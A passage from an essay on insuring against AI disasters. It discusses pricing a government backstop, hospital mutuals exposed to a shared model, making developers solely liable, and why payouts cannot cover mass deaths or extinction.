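A state backstop is hard to price. In 2001, supporters of the White House's first plan for terrorism cover argued that the government could not work out the right premium, and the Act Congress passed a year later charged insurers nothing in advance. The same could easily happen with AI. If the chance of disaster in the base example is between 1% and 9%, the fair charge for the layer above $100 million is between $2 million and $18 million. A firm that goes by the average and has a rival will invest at once if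 the charge is below $3.8 million and wait if it is higher, so the government's guess would decide when the firm invests.

Leung and colleagues expect a state backstop to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. They think mutuals and other member-owned insurers will come sooner, in industries whose firms face similar AI risks. A mutual of hospitals could handle scattered errors well, but if all its members relied on the same model, one fault could cause losses at many of them at once.

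The law could do more for hospitals by changing who is liable. Trout and colleagues suggest making one party solely liable to the victims of a catastrophic failure. If that party were the developer, a hospital would no longer need insurance against a disaster it couldn't have prevented, and the company best able to prevent the disaster would bear the cost. Congress did almost the reverse when it protected DuPont and other suppliers of implant materials from liability.

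### Losses that money cannot repair

All these schemes can pay only up to a limit. Trout and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone. A fund as large as the nuclear industry's would have covered less than 0.2% of that. Payouts also can't reverse deaths, though they can support the families of people who die.

No payment can compensate anyone for extinction. Insurance could reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, if insurers worried about smaller disasters required developers to take precautions that also prevented the largest one. This might work for security against model theft, which protects against both. It would work less well for dangers that appear only in models much more capable than any the insurers have seen.

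The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whom Trout and colleagues cite, wants courts to award extra damages after a near miss, so that developers pay in advance for disasters after which nobody could sue. American agencies value each death prevented at $10 million, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at $3,400 trillion. Even if there were a thousand near misses for every extinction, the damages for each near miss would have to be $3.4 trillion, more than any developer could pay.
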